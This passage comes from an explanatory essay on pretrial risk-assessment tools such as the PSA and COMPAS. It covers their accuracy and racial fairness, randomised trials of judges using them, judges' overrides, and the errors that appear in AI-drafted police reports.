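Recalibrating the tool can't close a gap of that size. Rescaling the scores keeps everyone in the same order, so flagging the same number of people would still pick out the same people. Setting a very high cut-off would make a larger share of the flags correct, but the tool would flag very few people and miss nearly all of those who are later arrested for a violent offence.

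Pollanen also calculates that, at a hit rate of 11%, a court would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. This assumes that every new arrest reflects a real offence that detention would have prevented. In Arnold Ventures' *Data vs. Anecdotes in a Fight Over New Mexico's Bail Reform*, a researcher who studied the state's data gives a higher figure of 20 or 30 people for each violent felony. A higher figure is expected because violent felonies are rarer than violent arrests overall. Arnold Ventures supports the reform, which the article defends.

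It is hard to say whether one in nine is too low to justify detention. Federal law requires clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably protect the public, and US judges in an old survey put "clear and convincing" at about 75%. Pollanen compares the two numbers but rightly presents this only as an analogy. The standard applies to the judge's finding that the person is too dangerous to release, and the law does not specify how likely violence must be for that finding. A judge could be quite sure that a defendant has an 11% chance of a violent arrest and also think that 11% is too high a risk to allow release. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson asked in 2018 what probability would be enough, and US courts have not settled on one.

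It seems clear that judges should know how often a flag is correct, because "high risk" suggests a probability well above one in nine. Pollanen proposes printing this rate on the report and advises against using a flag for detention when it is right less than 20% of the time. Neither New Mexico flag meets that threshold. This argument applies only to detention, and a flag that is right one time in eight may still be a sensible way to decide who gets an extra phone call.

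### What the studies count

All of these figures compare the scores with court and police records, which are a poor substitute for what a judge wants to know.

New arrests are an imperfect measure of new offences, because police never hear about many crimes and how many they detect depends on where they patrol. Someone who offends without getting caught counts as a success, and someone arrested by mistake counts as a failure.

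*How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), which uses data on more than 15,000 New Mexico felony defendants, criticises many studies for counting serious felonies and petty misdemeanours together. In Bernalillo County, 39% of the people with new charges were charged with nothing worse than a misdemeanour. Among defendants with the highest new-arrest score, 30.2% had a new charge but only 18.1% had a new felony charge, and most of the new felonies were of the least serious degree.

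Arrest counts can also be wrong. Severson and colleagues looked up cases by hand and compared the results with the state's data. The two agreed on violent arrests in 95.7% of cases, but only about 6% of cases had a violent arrest, so disagreement in 4.3% is large by comparison. Errors like these tend to make any tool look less accurate than it is.

A missed court date is easier to record, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust it more because it depends less on police resources. But the law allows detention because a defendant might flee, and the usual record is a warrant for a missed date, which doesn't distinguish a person who left the country from one who missed the bus. Many absences are clearly not attempts to flee. In a 2020 study in New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text-message reminders, which are unlikely to stop anyone planning to run, cut missed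 court dates for minor offences by about a fifth.

The hardest problem to fix is that detained people have no outcomes to count. Severson and Ferguson could use 22,387 of their 59,642 cases. They dropped 9,901 because the defendant had spent no time in the community before the case closed. In Pennington County, Zottola and colleagues had to drop 2,956 cases with money bail because the data did not show who had paid it and gone home, so they tested the tool only on people released on a promise to return.

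The 2025 New Mexico study was meant to cover only people released before trial, but its sample summary lists 83.4% of cases as released. If the remaining cases include people who stayed in jail, they would count as having come to court and avoided arrest, which would make people with high scores look less risky than they are.

Leaving out detained people can distort the measured accuracy of a tool because judges don't detain at random. They see things that are not in the formula, such as a threat in the police statement. If they detain the most worrying people among those with high scores, the high scorers they release will be safer than average for their score, and the tool will look worse than it is. Some researchers fill the gap by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, but that ignores whatever made the judge detain them.

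*COMBO and COMMA* (2025), a statistics paper, tests the release-or-detain recommendation of Virginia's pre-trial instrument on people whom judges released, and the AUC is 0.496. For a yes/no recommendation, that means the people who later missed court or had a new arrest were no more likely to have had a "detain" recommendation than the people who did neither. The recommendation may be useless. But because the test covers only released people, judges may also have rejected "detain" recommendations for the right people. The AUC is consistent with both explanations. A statistical model in the same paper, which corrects for errors in the recorded decisions, has an AUC of 0.668 on the same people.

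The studies lack outcomes for detained defendants. If those defendants are more dangerous than released ones, the true rate of violence is higher than the studies show, and more of the violence flags would be right. Pollanen considers this the strongest objection to the argument and tests it by doubling the rate from 3% to 6%. The likelihood ratio needed for a flag to be right half the time falls from 32 to about 16, which is still far above what any current tool achieves.

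### When the court changes and the formula doesn't

The PSA's developers based its weights on cases closed by 2013. Since then many places have cut back cash bail, set up reminder systems or changed how often defendants must come to court, and each change affects how many defendants miss court or are rearrested, and which ones. In a 2018 law review article, John Logan Koepke and David Robinson called the results "zombie predictions", forecasts based on a bail system that no longer exists. Reminders would make the old predicted failure rates too high. Releasing people who would once have stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail could make the rates either too high or too low.

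In March 2022 the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered courts to hold regular status hearings for defendants who were out of custody. Bernalillo County recorded 21 such hearings between 2017 and 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023, and each one is another date a defendant can miss. The share of defendants who missed court was 19.7% in cases opened before the pandemic, 29.7% in cases opened between March 2020 and early May 2023, and 33.5% in cases opened after that. The 33.5% figure is less reliable because it covers only the final weeks of the study. Severson and Ferguson think the added hearings are probably the main reason more defendants missed court. New arrests did not change significantly.

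The AUC did not reflect these changes. For missed court, it was 0.64 in the county's first validation, published in 2021, and 0.66 in the second. The score still ranked people about as well as before, but the chance of missing court had risen at each score. Percentages from 2019 would have been badly wrong by 2023, so a county that tracks only the AUC could overlook the kind of drift that matters most to a judge.

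### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about whom the mistakes affect began in May 2016, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

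Among defendants with no new charge, 44.9% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did have a new charge, 47.7% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A medium or high score was right about equally often for both groups, 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Three researchers outside the company, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, also published a rebuttal, reporting AUCs of about 0.7 for both groups.

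Both sets of figures were correct and came from the same data. This was possible partly because the two groups had different rates of new charges, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

### Why a tool can't satisfy both sides

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 released people. In group A, 40% are arrested again, and in group B, 20% are. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags are arrested again, and it flags 60% of those who are arrested again.

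| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 240 | 120 |
| All flags, if 60% are correct | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 160 | 80 |
| People with no new arrest | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 160 of 600 = 26.7% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

People in group A who are not arrested are almost three times as likely to have been flagged as people in group B who are not arrested, even though the tool works the same way for both groups. Group A has more people who will be arrested, so the tool has to flag more people there to catch the same share of them. The same share of flags is wrong in both groups, so group A has more wrong flags, spread over a smaller number of people who are not arrested.

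The general rule takes one line. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, c the share of flags that are correct, and s the share of those arrests that the tool catches. Then:

false positive rate = s × (1 − c) / c × p / (1 − p)

If c and s are the same for both groups, the group with the higher p has the higher false positive rate, unless the tool is perfect (c = 1) or catches nobody (s = 0). If p is also the same, the rates match. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in a 2017 paper on COMPAS. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that give each person a probability.

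A designer can equalise a different pair of measures, but another measure then becomes unequal. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 10% while still catching 60% of arrests, the tool could wrongly flag only 60 people in that group. Of its 300 flags there, 240 would be correct, so a flag would be right 80% of the time in group A but 60% in group B.

ProPublica compared false positive rates because they show what happens to people who would have stayed out of trouble. A bail system most needs to protect these people, and in Broward County the Black defendants among them were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as higher risk. Northpointe compared how often flags were correct, because a judge sees the flag without knowing the outcome. If a flag were right 80% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, a judge who ignored race would misread it, and a judge who allowed for race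 would be treating defendants differently because of it. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes the dispute as a disagreement about which kinds of errors matter once a tool's overall accuracy is about equal across groups.

The argument's weakest point is that it takes the 40% and 20% as given, even though they are arrest rates. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and a tool whose flags are "equally correct" is only equally good at predicting arrests.

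Heavier policing can also make the information behind a score less reliable. Pollanen models two groups that commit violence at the same rate, 3%. The tool counts ten yes/no items, such as past arrests, and flags people with enough of them. Among people who will not be violent, each item is present 15% of the time in the less policed group and 35% of the time in the more policed one. The tool flags 62.4% of the people who will be violent in both groups. It also wrongly flags 1.1% of the others in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed one. As a result, 64% of the people flagged in the less policed group will be violent, compared with 11% in the more policed one.

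No real tool does as well as the 64%, so the sizes of the model's effects mean little, but their direction is believable. The model assumes that extra policing adds nothing to the records of people who will be violent. When Pollanen relaxes this assumption, the gap between the groups shrinks only slightly. In the Broward County data, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate on the COMPAS violence scale was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). These figures fit the model but do not show that policing caused the difference.

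### What studies find across groups today

Most recent studies find that the tools predict about as well for one racial group as for another. Of the eleven studies that compared groups in the 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues, three found weaker prediction for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that these studies mostly used the kind of measure Northpointe preferred, and that comparing false positive rates might well have given a different result. Given the arithmetic above, a different result is almost unavoidable wherever arrest rates differ between groups.

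NAPSA (2024), the US association of pretrial agencies, lists 17 validation studies of various tools and marks whether each found racial bias. Sixteen tested for it, and twelve of those found none. The four that found bias were two studies in Minnesota, one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (for missed court dates only), and Skog and Lacoe (2021), *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*.

That tally probably makes the tools look better than they are. Zottola and colleagues summarise eight PSA studies that tested whether the link between score and outcome differs by race. Five found a difference for missed court dates and three for new arrests, but none did for violent arrests. Three of these studies, from Kentucky, Harris County in Texas and Fulton County in Georgia, are also on NAPSA's list, which counts them as finding no bias. The same study can therefore be counted as finding bias or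 not, depending on which of its tests a summary uses.

The PSA performed fairly well in Bernalillo County. Its AUC for predicting missed court dates was 0.66 or 0.67 for Hispanic, white, Native American and Black defendants. The violence flag was weaker, with an AUC of 0.53 for Black defendants, which is close to a coin toss, and 0.59 for white defendants. But only about 108 Black defendants in the study had a new violent arrest, so the difference could be due to chance.

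Pennington County had the worst results. Native American people make up about 10% of its population, about half of its jail population and 63% of the cases in the study. The failure-to-appear score had an AUC of 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, for Native American defendants. In the latter group, 43% of those rated least likely to miss court made all their court dates, compared with 60% of those rated most likely to miss court.

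The county's record-keeping may explain part of this. Staff could enter only one outcome per case, whichever came first, so a person with a new arrest could not also count as having missed court. Among Native American defendants, 52% of those with the highest new-arrest score had a new arrest, against 17% of those with the lowest. Many people with long criminal records would therefore have been recorded as arrested before they could miss a court date, which would make them look reliable. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the same rule applied to white defendants, whose results were in the expected direction.

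The rule also casts doubt on the study's most favorable finding, that about two-thirds of released people came to court and had no new arrest. In the study, 1,700 cases had a missed date and 1,697 had a new arrest. If no case can be in both groups, only about a quarter of cases had neither.

Zottola and colleagues advise the county not to use the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions. If the county does use the score, they suggest using it to offer voluntary help with getting to court. This would also greatly reduce the fairness problem, because an offer of help does very little harm to someone wrongly flagged as likely to miss court. Policy Research Associates, where they did the research, cites the study as an example of how local conditions can weaken a tool that works well elsewhere.

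Differences in accuracy between men and women follow no clear pattern. In Pennington County, the failure-to-appear score was no better than chance for women (0.52, against 0.56 for men), but in the two New Mexico districts it was slightly more accurate for women (0.73) than for men (0.70). Research on other criminal justice tools has found that leaving sex out of the formula, as the PSA does, can overstate women's risk. In Bernalillo County, 3.4% of women and 5.3% of men were arrested on a new violent charge.

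Many places lack the data to check whether their tool works equally well for everyone. In the two New Mexico districts, where the PSA did best overall, race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of cases, so Severson and colleagues could compare men with women but could not test the scores by race.

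## What judges do with a score

A risk score affects a defendant only through the judge's decision, and the judge can follow the recommendation, override it or not read it. The score's accuracy therefore matters little if judges decide as they would have without it. To measure a score's effect, researchers have to compare judges' decisions with and without it for similar defendants. A group centred on Harvard's Access to Justice Lab has reported two randomised trials that do this with the PSA, one in Wisconsin and one in Utah.

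### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran its trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to Imai, Jiang and colleagues, a clerk numbered each case in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not predict a case's number, so they could not steer it into either group. In every case the judge had the arresting officer's sworn account, and the lawyers sometimes added what they knew about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond.

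Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases, one per defendant, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Without the printout, the judge's decision matched what the tool would have recommended in 69.9% of cases. With it, the two matched in 75.5%, so the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review mistakenly gives the first figure, rounded to 70%, as the rate at which judges who had the score followed it.

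The overall use of bail barely changed. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group and set cash bail in 238 cases without the printout and 243 with it, so the printout mainly affected which defendants had to pay.

To assess whether these decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues call a signature bond correct if the person then comes to court or stays out of trouble, and cash bail correct if the person would not have done so on a signature bond. Nobody can observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved without it, but randomisation partly solves this problem because both groups contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. If more people in one group get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, that group must have fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions, by the same amount.

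In the raw counts for new arrests, for example, 53.1% of defendants got a signature bond and had no new arrest when the judge had the printout, against 52.4% without it, so unnecessary bail decisions fell by 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes lowered the judge's error rate by about 1.7 points. The margin of error on these raw counts is roughly seven points either way, and the same calculation for missed court dates gives a small rise in errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for differences between defendants, found no significant change in errors for missed court, new arrests or violent arrests. The trial therefore gives no sign of a large benefit, but it could have missed a small one.

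Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The effect on decisions was clearer for some scores than for others. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% when the judge did not, and most of the difference was made up by bail of $500 or less. Outcomes barely changed. New arrests occurred among 28% of people in the group with the printout and 27% in the group without it. They found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial disparities either. Arnold Ventures, which funds the PSA, helped pay for the research, so the funding gives no reason to suspect a bias towards finding no effect.

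Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as best guesses. The scores did not separate people well by risk in Dane County, where the share who missed court rose only modestly from the lowest score to the highest. Bail also seems to have changed people's behavior very little. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested if released on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could have done little to help judges prevent missed court dates or arrests through bail.

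Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question whether such a trial can show what would happen if a county adopted the score for everyone. The data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed came from one judge, who saw the score in about half of the cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge may ignore a score that is missing every other time but come to rely on one that is always there. The judge could pay less attention to the score after seeing too many high-risk labels or seeing the tool make mistakes. A judge may also learn from the cases with a score which defendants the tool rates as risky and apply this to the cases without one, which would make the score look less influential than it is.

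Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only each defendant's first arrest, partly to stop one case from influencing another. This prevents a defendant's earlier case from affecting a later one, but judges could still apply what they learn from cases with scores to cases without them. A better design would give different judges the score in different shares of their cases, though that would need many more judges than Dane County could supply.

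### Whether the tool alone would do better

Judges decided every case in Dane County, but the researchers also had the tool's recommendation for each one. When the judge gave a signature bond, the researchers could see how the person behaved and therefore whether the recommendation was right. When the judge set cash bail and the tool recommended release, they calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had.

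The resulting ranges show that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants. The tool did not make up for the extra bail by catching more people who went on to miss court or be arrested. Most differences in missed court and new arrests were not statistically significant, including those for white defendants and for women. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judge in every group they checked.

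The researchers also varied the weight given to each kind of error, since someone who cares much more about preventing arrests than about avoiding unnecessary bail might still prefer the tool. For violent arrests, the judge did better than the tool when an unnecessary bail decision counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those values the results were inconclusive, and they did not show the tool doing better at any weight.

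The tool's greater harshness mostly reflects Dane County's decision framework. The tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, and the judge set it for about 25%. If the county had moved the cut-off so that the tool recommended bail only as often as the judge set it, much of the extra harshness would have gone, without any change to the scores.

### The Utah trial

The Utah trial was five times as large, with 9,855 first-arrest cases from four counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues assigned defendants rather than cases to the two groups, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges ruled on probable cause and bail together in an online system, without a hearing.

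The table compares the two trials. The figures are shares of all cases in each group, some calculated from the published counts. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| | Dane, no score | Dane, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge released | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge set bail, tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
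| Judge released, tool did not recommend it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In Utah, judges set cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it. Counting only the cases where the tool recommended release, they set cash bail in about 80% without the score and 72% with it.

The tool recommended release for about two thirds of defendants in both places, so it was harsher than the Dane County judge and more lenient than the Utah judges. The judges' circumstances may explain much of the difference between them. Utah judges saw only the police account, and a later hearing could change their decision, which probably makes them more willing to be cautious at first. But the trial compares judges with and without a score, so it cannot show why Utah judges are stricter to begin with.

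The score raised agreement by about six points in both trials. As a result, judges in Utah released 23.6% of defendants instead of 18.3%. The rearrest rates that Imai, Shin and colleagues publish for each combination of decision and recommendation imply that about 16% of defendants in the group without the score were arrested again within two years, against 17% in the group with it, a gap that could easily be chance. Among people the tool recommended releasing, those whom the judge held to bail were arrested again more often than those whom the judge released (14.0% against 9.8% in the group without the score). This does not prove the judges right, because they may have picked out the riskier people without bail preventing any arrests.

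### Why a prediction is not yet a reason for bail

A risk score estimates what a defendant will do after release. A judge considering bail also needs to know what the same person would do with bail, which the score does not estimate. Imai, Shin and colleagues sort defendants into four types by whether they would be arrested again under each decision. "Safe" people would not be arrested either way, and "hopeless" people would be arrested either way. In "preventable" cases, bail would prevent an arrest. In "backlash" cases, bail would cause one, perhaps because the person loses a job while raising the money.

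Suppose two groups of 100 defendants have the same risk score, and 30 people in each would have a new arrest if released.

| Type | New arrest if released | New arrest with bail | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 70 | 65 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 15 | 3 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 5 |

Bail would cut arrests in group A from 30 to 15 but raise them in group B from 30 to 32. A judge who saw only the scores would treat the groups alike.

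To turn this into a decision, let *a* be the chance of a new arrest after release and *b* the chance with bail. Count each arrest as a cost of 1 and each bail decision as a cost of *c*, for the burden on the defendant and the public. Release then costs *a* on average, and bail costs *c* + *b*, so bail is worth imposing only if

a − b > c

If *c* is 0.1, bail is justified in group A, where *a* − *b* is 0.15, but not in group B, where it is −0.02. A judge who decides from the risk score alone is in effect treating *b* as zero. Bail would then look justified for both groups, because *a* is 0.30 in each, which is more than 0.1.

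Imai, Shin and colleagues propose a "triage score", which would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each of the four types. Their method also lets a court add a penalty for regret, so that bail for a safe person counts as worse than bail for someone whose arrest it prevented. A penalty for each new arrest cannot capture this difference, because neither person is arrested again.

Nobody can observe the same person both released and on bail, so no method can determine for certain who belongs to which type. Imai, Shin and colleagues get around this by restricting the costs to a form for which averages are enough. They estimate the averages by comparing people who looked alike on paper but got different decisions. This works only if the judges had no relevant information that the researchers lacked. That is more plausible than usual for the Utah files, because there was no hearing and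 the researchers had the documents the judges read. They also used a language model to convert the officers' statements into numbers, so that the comparison would account for the wording. Still, a judge might have remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

The researchers used the framework to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and a simple rule that a computer derived from the data. They did not build a triage score for any court, and the main results do not cover decisions made by the PSA alone. Whether the judge did better with the PSA depended on the weights the researchers gave to undesirable results such as bail and regret. The more weight they gave to bail, the more often the judge did better with the PSA, because judges who had it released more people. For many combinations of weights the comparison was inconclusive. The computer's rule held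 up better than either group of judges as the weights on bail and regret rose, as one would expect of a rule designed to minimise the weighted total.

A county that wanted to use such a score would have to choose *c* in public. Decision frameworks already contain a similar choice, but a judge who sees a coloured box can't tell what was chosen.

### Algorithms against judges at the same release rate

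The most optimistic results come from a 2018 study of past bail decisions in New York City. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec and the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a machine-learning model to predict missed court dates, the only risk that New York judges may consider. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained additional defendants from all along the risk scale, not just the next-riskiest. Judges in general put too much weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people with minor charges and detaining low-risk people with serious ones.

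In the simulation, the model could have cut failures by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures, and reduced racial disparities at the same time. These figures assume that the computer made every decision, whereas real judges would have seen its predictions and overridden some of them. Because cases are assigned to judges by chance, the researchers could use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how some of those detained by strict judges would have behaved. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, they had to try out different assumptions.

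Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges with a model only where they made those mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether replacing them in every case helped depended on how one weighs the outcomes.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who were given risk scores in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first to adopt them. They compared each judge's decisions with what would have happened if the judge had released the same share of defendants strictly by score, lowest risk first. The average judge's overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm,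 and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden its recommendations at random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges set money bail more often and gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After one of their other defendants was arrested for serious violence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people, although the arrest was not evidence about those people. Better judges more often ordered treatment for drug or mental health problems. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker group gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better group gave more to mental health, substance abuse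 and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The study covers 62 judges, so the successful group is only about six people, too few to draw firm conclusions from what they have in common. The finding about the other 90% is more reliable. It held when the researchers looked only at missed court dates, only at new arrests or only at violent ones, and when they changed how they estimated the behaviour of detained defendants.

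These results seem to contradict the Dane County finding that the judge did better than the tool. Most of the conflict comes from how the studies measure performance. Kleinberg and Angelova let the algorithm release as many people as the judges did, so they measure only who ranks defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as the county had set them, so a cut-off that recommended bail for too many people counted against the tool. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still make worse decisions if officials set its cut-off badly. Local differences may matter too, because the New York model was trained on New York cases and the PSA's weights did not come from Dane County.

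### How the effects faded in Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score before deciding on bail, and made release without money bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default by giving a reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept (2020).

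Stevenson's research with the economist Jennifer Doleac also examines how judges use a score, but at sentencing in Virginia. The state gave judges a risk score and recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk people convicted of non-violent offences. Judges overrode many of the recommendations, and according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi the tool's influence shrank over the years. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending.

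In both states, overrides differed by race. In Virginia, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants got longer ones. In Kentucky, Alex Albright reported in 2019 that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for a moderate-risk defendant who was Black than for a similar white defendant. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the new default more closely, so some of the racial gap came from differences between counties rather than within one judge's courtroom. A race-neutral score can therefore widen a disparity if judges follow it unevenly. Neither study can rule out that judges had relevant information missing from the records, although that information would have to differ by race among people with the same score.

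An obvious weakness of before-and-after studies like these is that other things change at the same time. A 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools and found lower incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of defendants were in custody before, that would mean about 39% afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, which seems too dismissive. A better reason to discount the result is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

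### Laboratories and interviews

In laboratory experiments, researchers can give everyone the same facts and change only the advice. In a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people predicting reoffending changed their answer in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, also in 2019, found that advice made people more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm alone. They also found that the effect of the advice differed by race for high-risk defendants.

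In most such experiments, researchers recruit members of the public online and pay them for accuracy. These participants do not face a defendant, a prosecutor or an election, and they see a tidy list of relevant facts, which real judges rarely get. Design details can also decide the result. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, ordinary people predicted about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after every answer whether it was right. In later experiments without that feedback, people did considerably worse. Judges almost never get immediate feedback, and they get none on the people they detain.

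Interviews, unlike court records, can show why judges ignore a tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument, describes judges who overwhelmingly disregarded its recommendations. Judges' use of such tools is more mixed in bail cases. Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines the tension between the tools and the institutions in which judges work, and links the choice to use a score to pressures within the court. Interviews rely on judges' accounts of their own decisions, which can be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges who say a score makes no difference may be similarly mistaken.

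### Deference or indifference

Judges in the Dane County and Utah trials came much closer to ignoring risk scores than to always following them. Critics of the scores often worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without thinking, while others say that judges ignore the scores. In Dane County, judges disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases without the score and 24.5% with it, which suggests that the score changed the judge's decision in about one in five of the cases where they would have disagreed. In Utah, disagreement fell from 57.7% to 51.7%, which suggests a change in about one in ten such cases. These rough estimates measure only the net effect and assume that the score never pushed a judge away from the tool's answer.

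Judges do respond in some cases, though the average doesn't show it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a period in Kentucky when judges got recommendations in only some cases. For defendants near the dividing line, a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, who could point to it if the defendant later did something terrible. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates also dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, although defendants on either side of the line had almost the same risk. In both places, the wording of the recommendation influenced judges separately from the prediction.

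Fear of blame can also make judges more willing to follow a tool's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which draws on the Kentucky and Virginia research, treats such political pressure as a barrier to any reform of sentencing and bail. That may be too sweeping, but judges are much more likely to have to answer in an election for releasing a defendant who kills somebody than for detaining someone unnecessarily.

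Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study, that courts have limited the tools' benefits by the way they introduced them, since nearly all simply hand judges the recommendation. Courts could require written reasons when judges override a recommendation, or show judges the results of their own decisions. Whether it would help if judges followed the recommendations more often depends on the place. In the city Angelova studied, it would probably mean fewer missed court dates and arrests at the same release rate. In Utah, it would mean releasing far more people. In Dane County, under the framework the county used in the trial, it would have meant more cash bail for people who did not need it.

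## Police reports and prosecution papers written with AI

A risk score helps the judge decide whether to release someone. The judge must also decide whether the police had grounds for the arrest, usually from little more than the officer's written statement. The judge takes that statement as true, so an invented fact in it counts as much as a real one.

Prosecutors use the statement when choosing charges, defence lawyers use it when advising on a plea, and the officer may reread it before testifying months later.

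### How the software drafts a report

The software transcribes the body camera's recording or the officer's dictation, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a narrative in the usual style of a police report. The officer edits and signs the draft, and many departments also require a supervisor's approval.

Mistakes can start in the transcript. In a 2020 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five large companies' speech recognition on recorded interviews and found about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The technology has improved a lot since then, but a roadside recording with traffic, a police radio and three people talking is harder to transcribe than an interview. One misheard word can reverse the meaning, as when "I didn't hit him" becomes "I did hit him".

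The language model can add mistakes of its own. In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, told a local television station about a draft report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. That mistake did no harm because nobody would sign such a report, but a plausible mistake is more dangerous. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which covers Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives drafted with AI. It gave the example of an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

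Audio also doesn't capture much of what an officer relies on, such as a smell, a stagger or a hand moving towards a pocket. Draft One, Axon's report-writing product, leaves marked gaps for the officer to fill. But an officer who reads a fluent account that already includes the usual details may struggle to tell what they remember from what they have just read. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in 2024 that officers should therefore write down what they remember before they see any draft.

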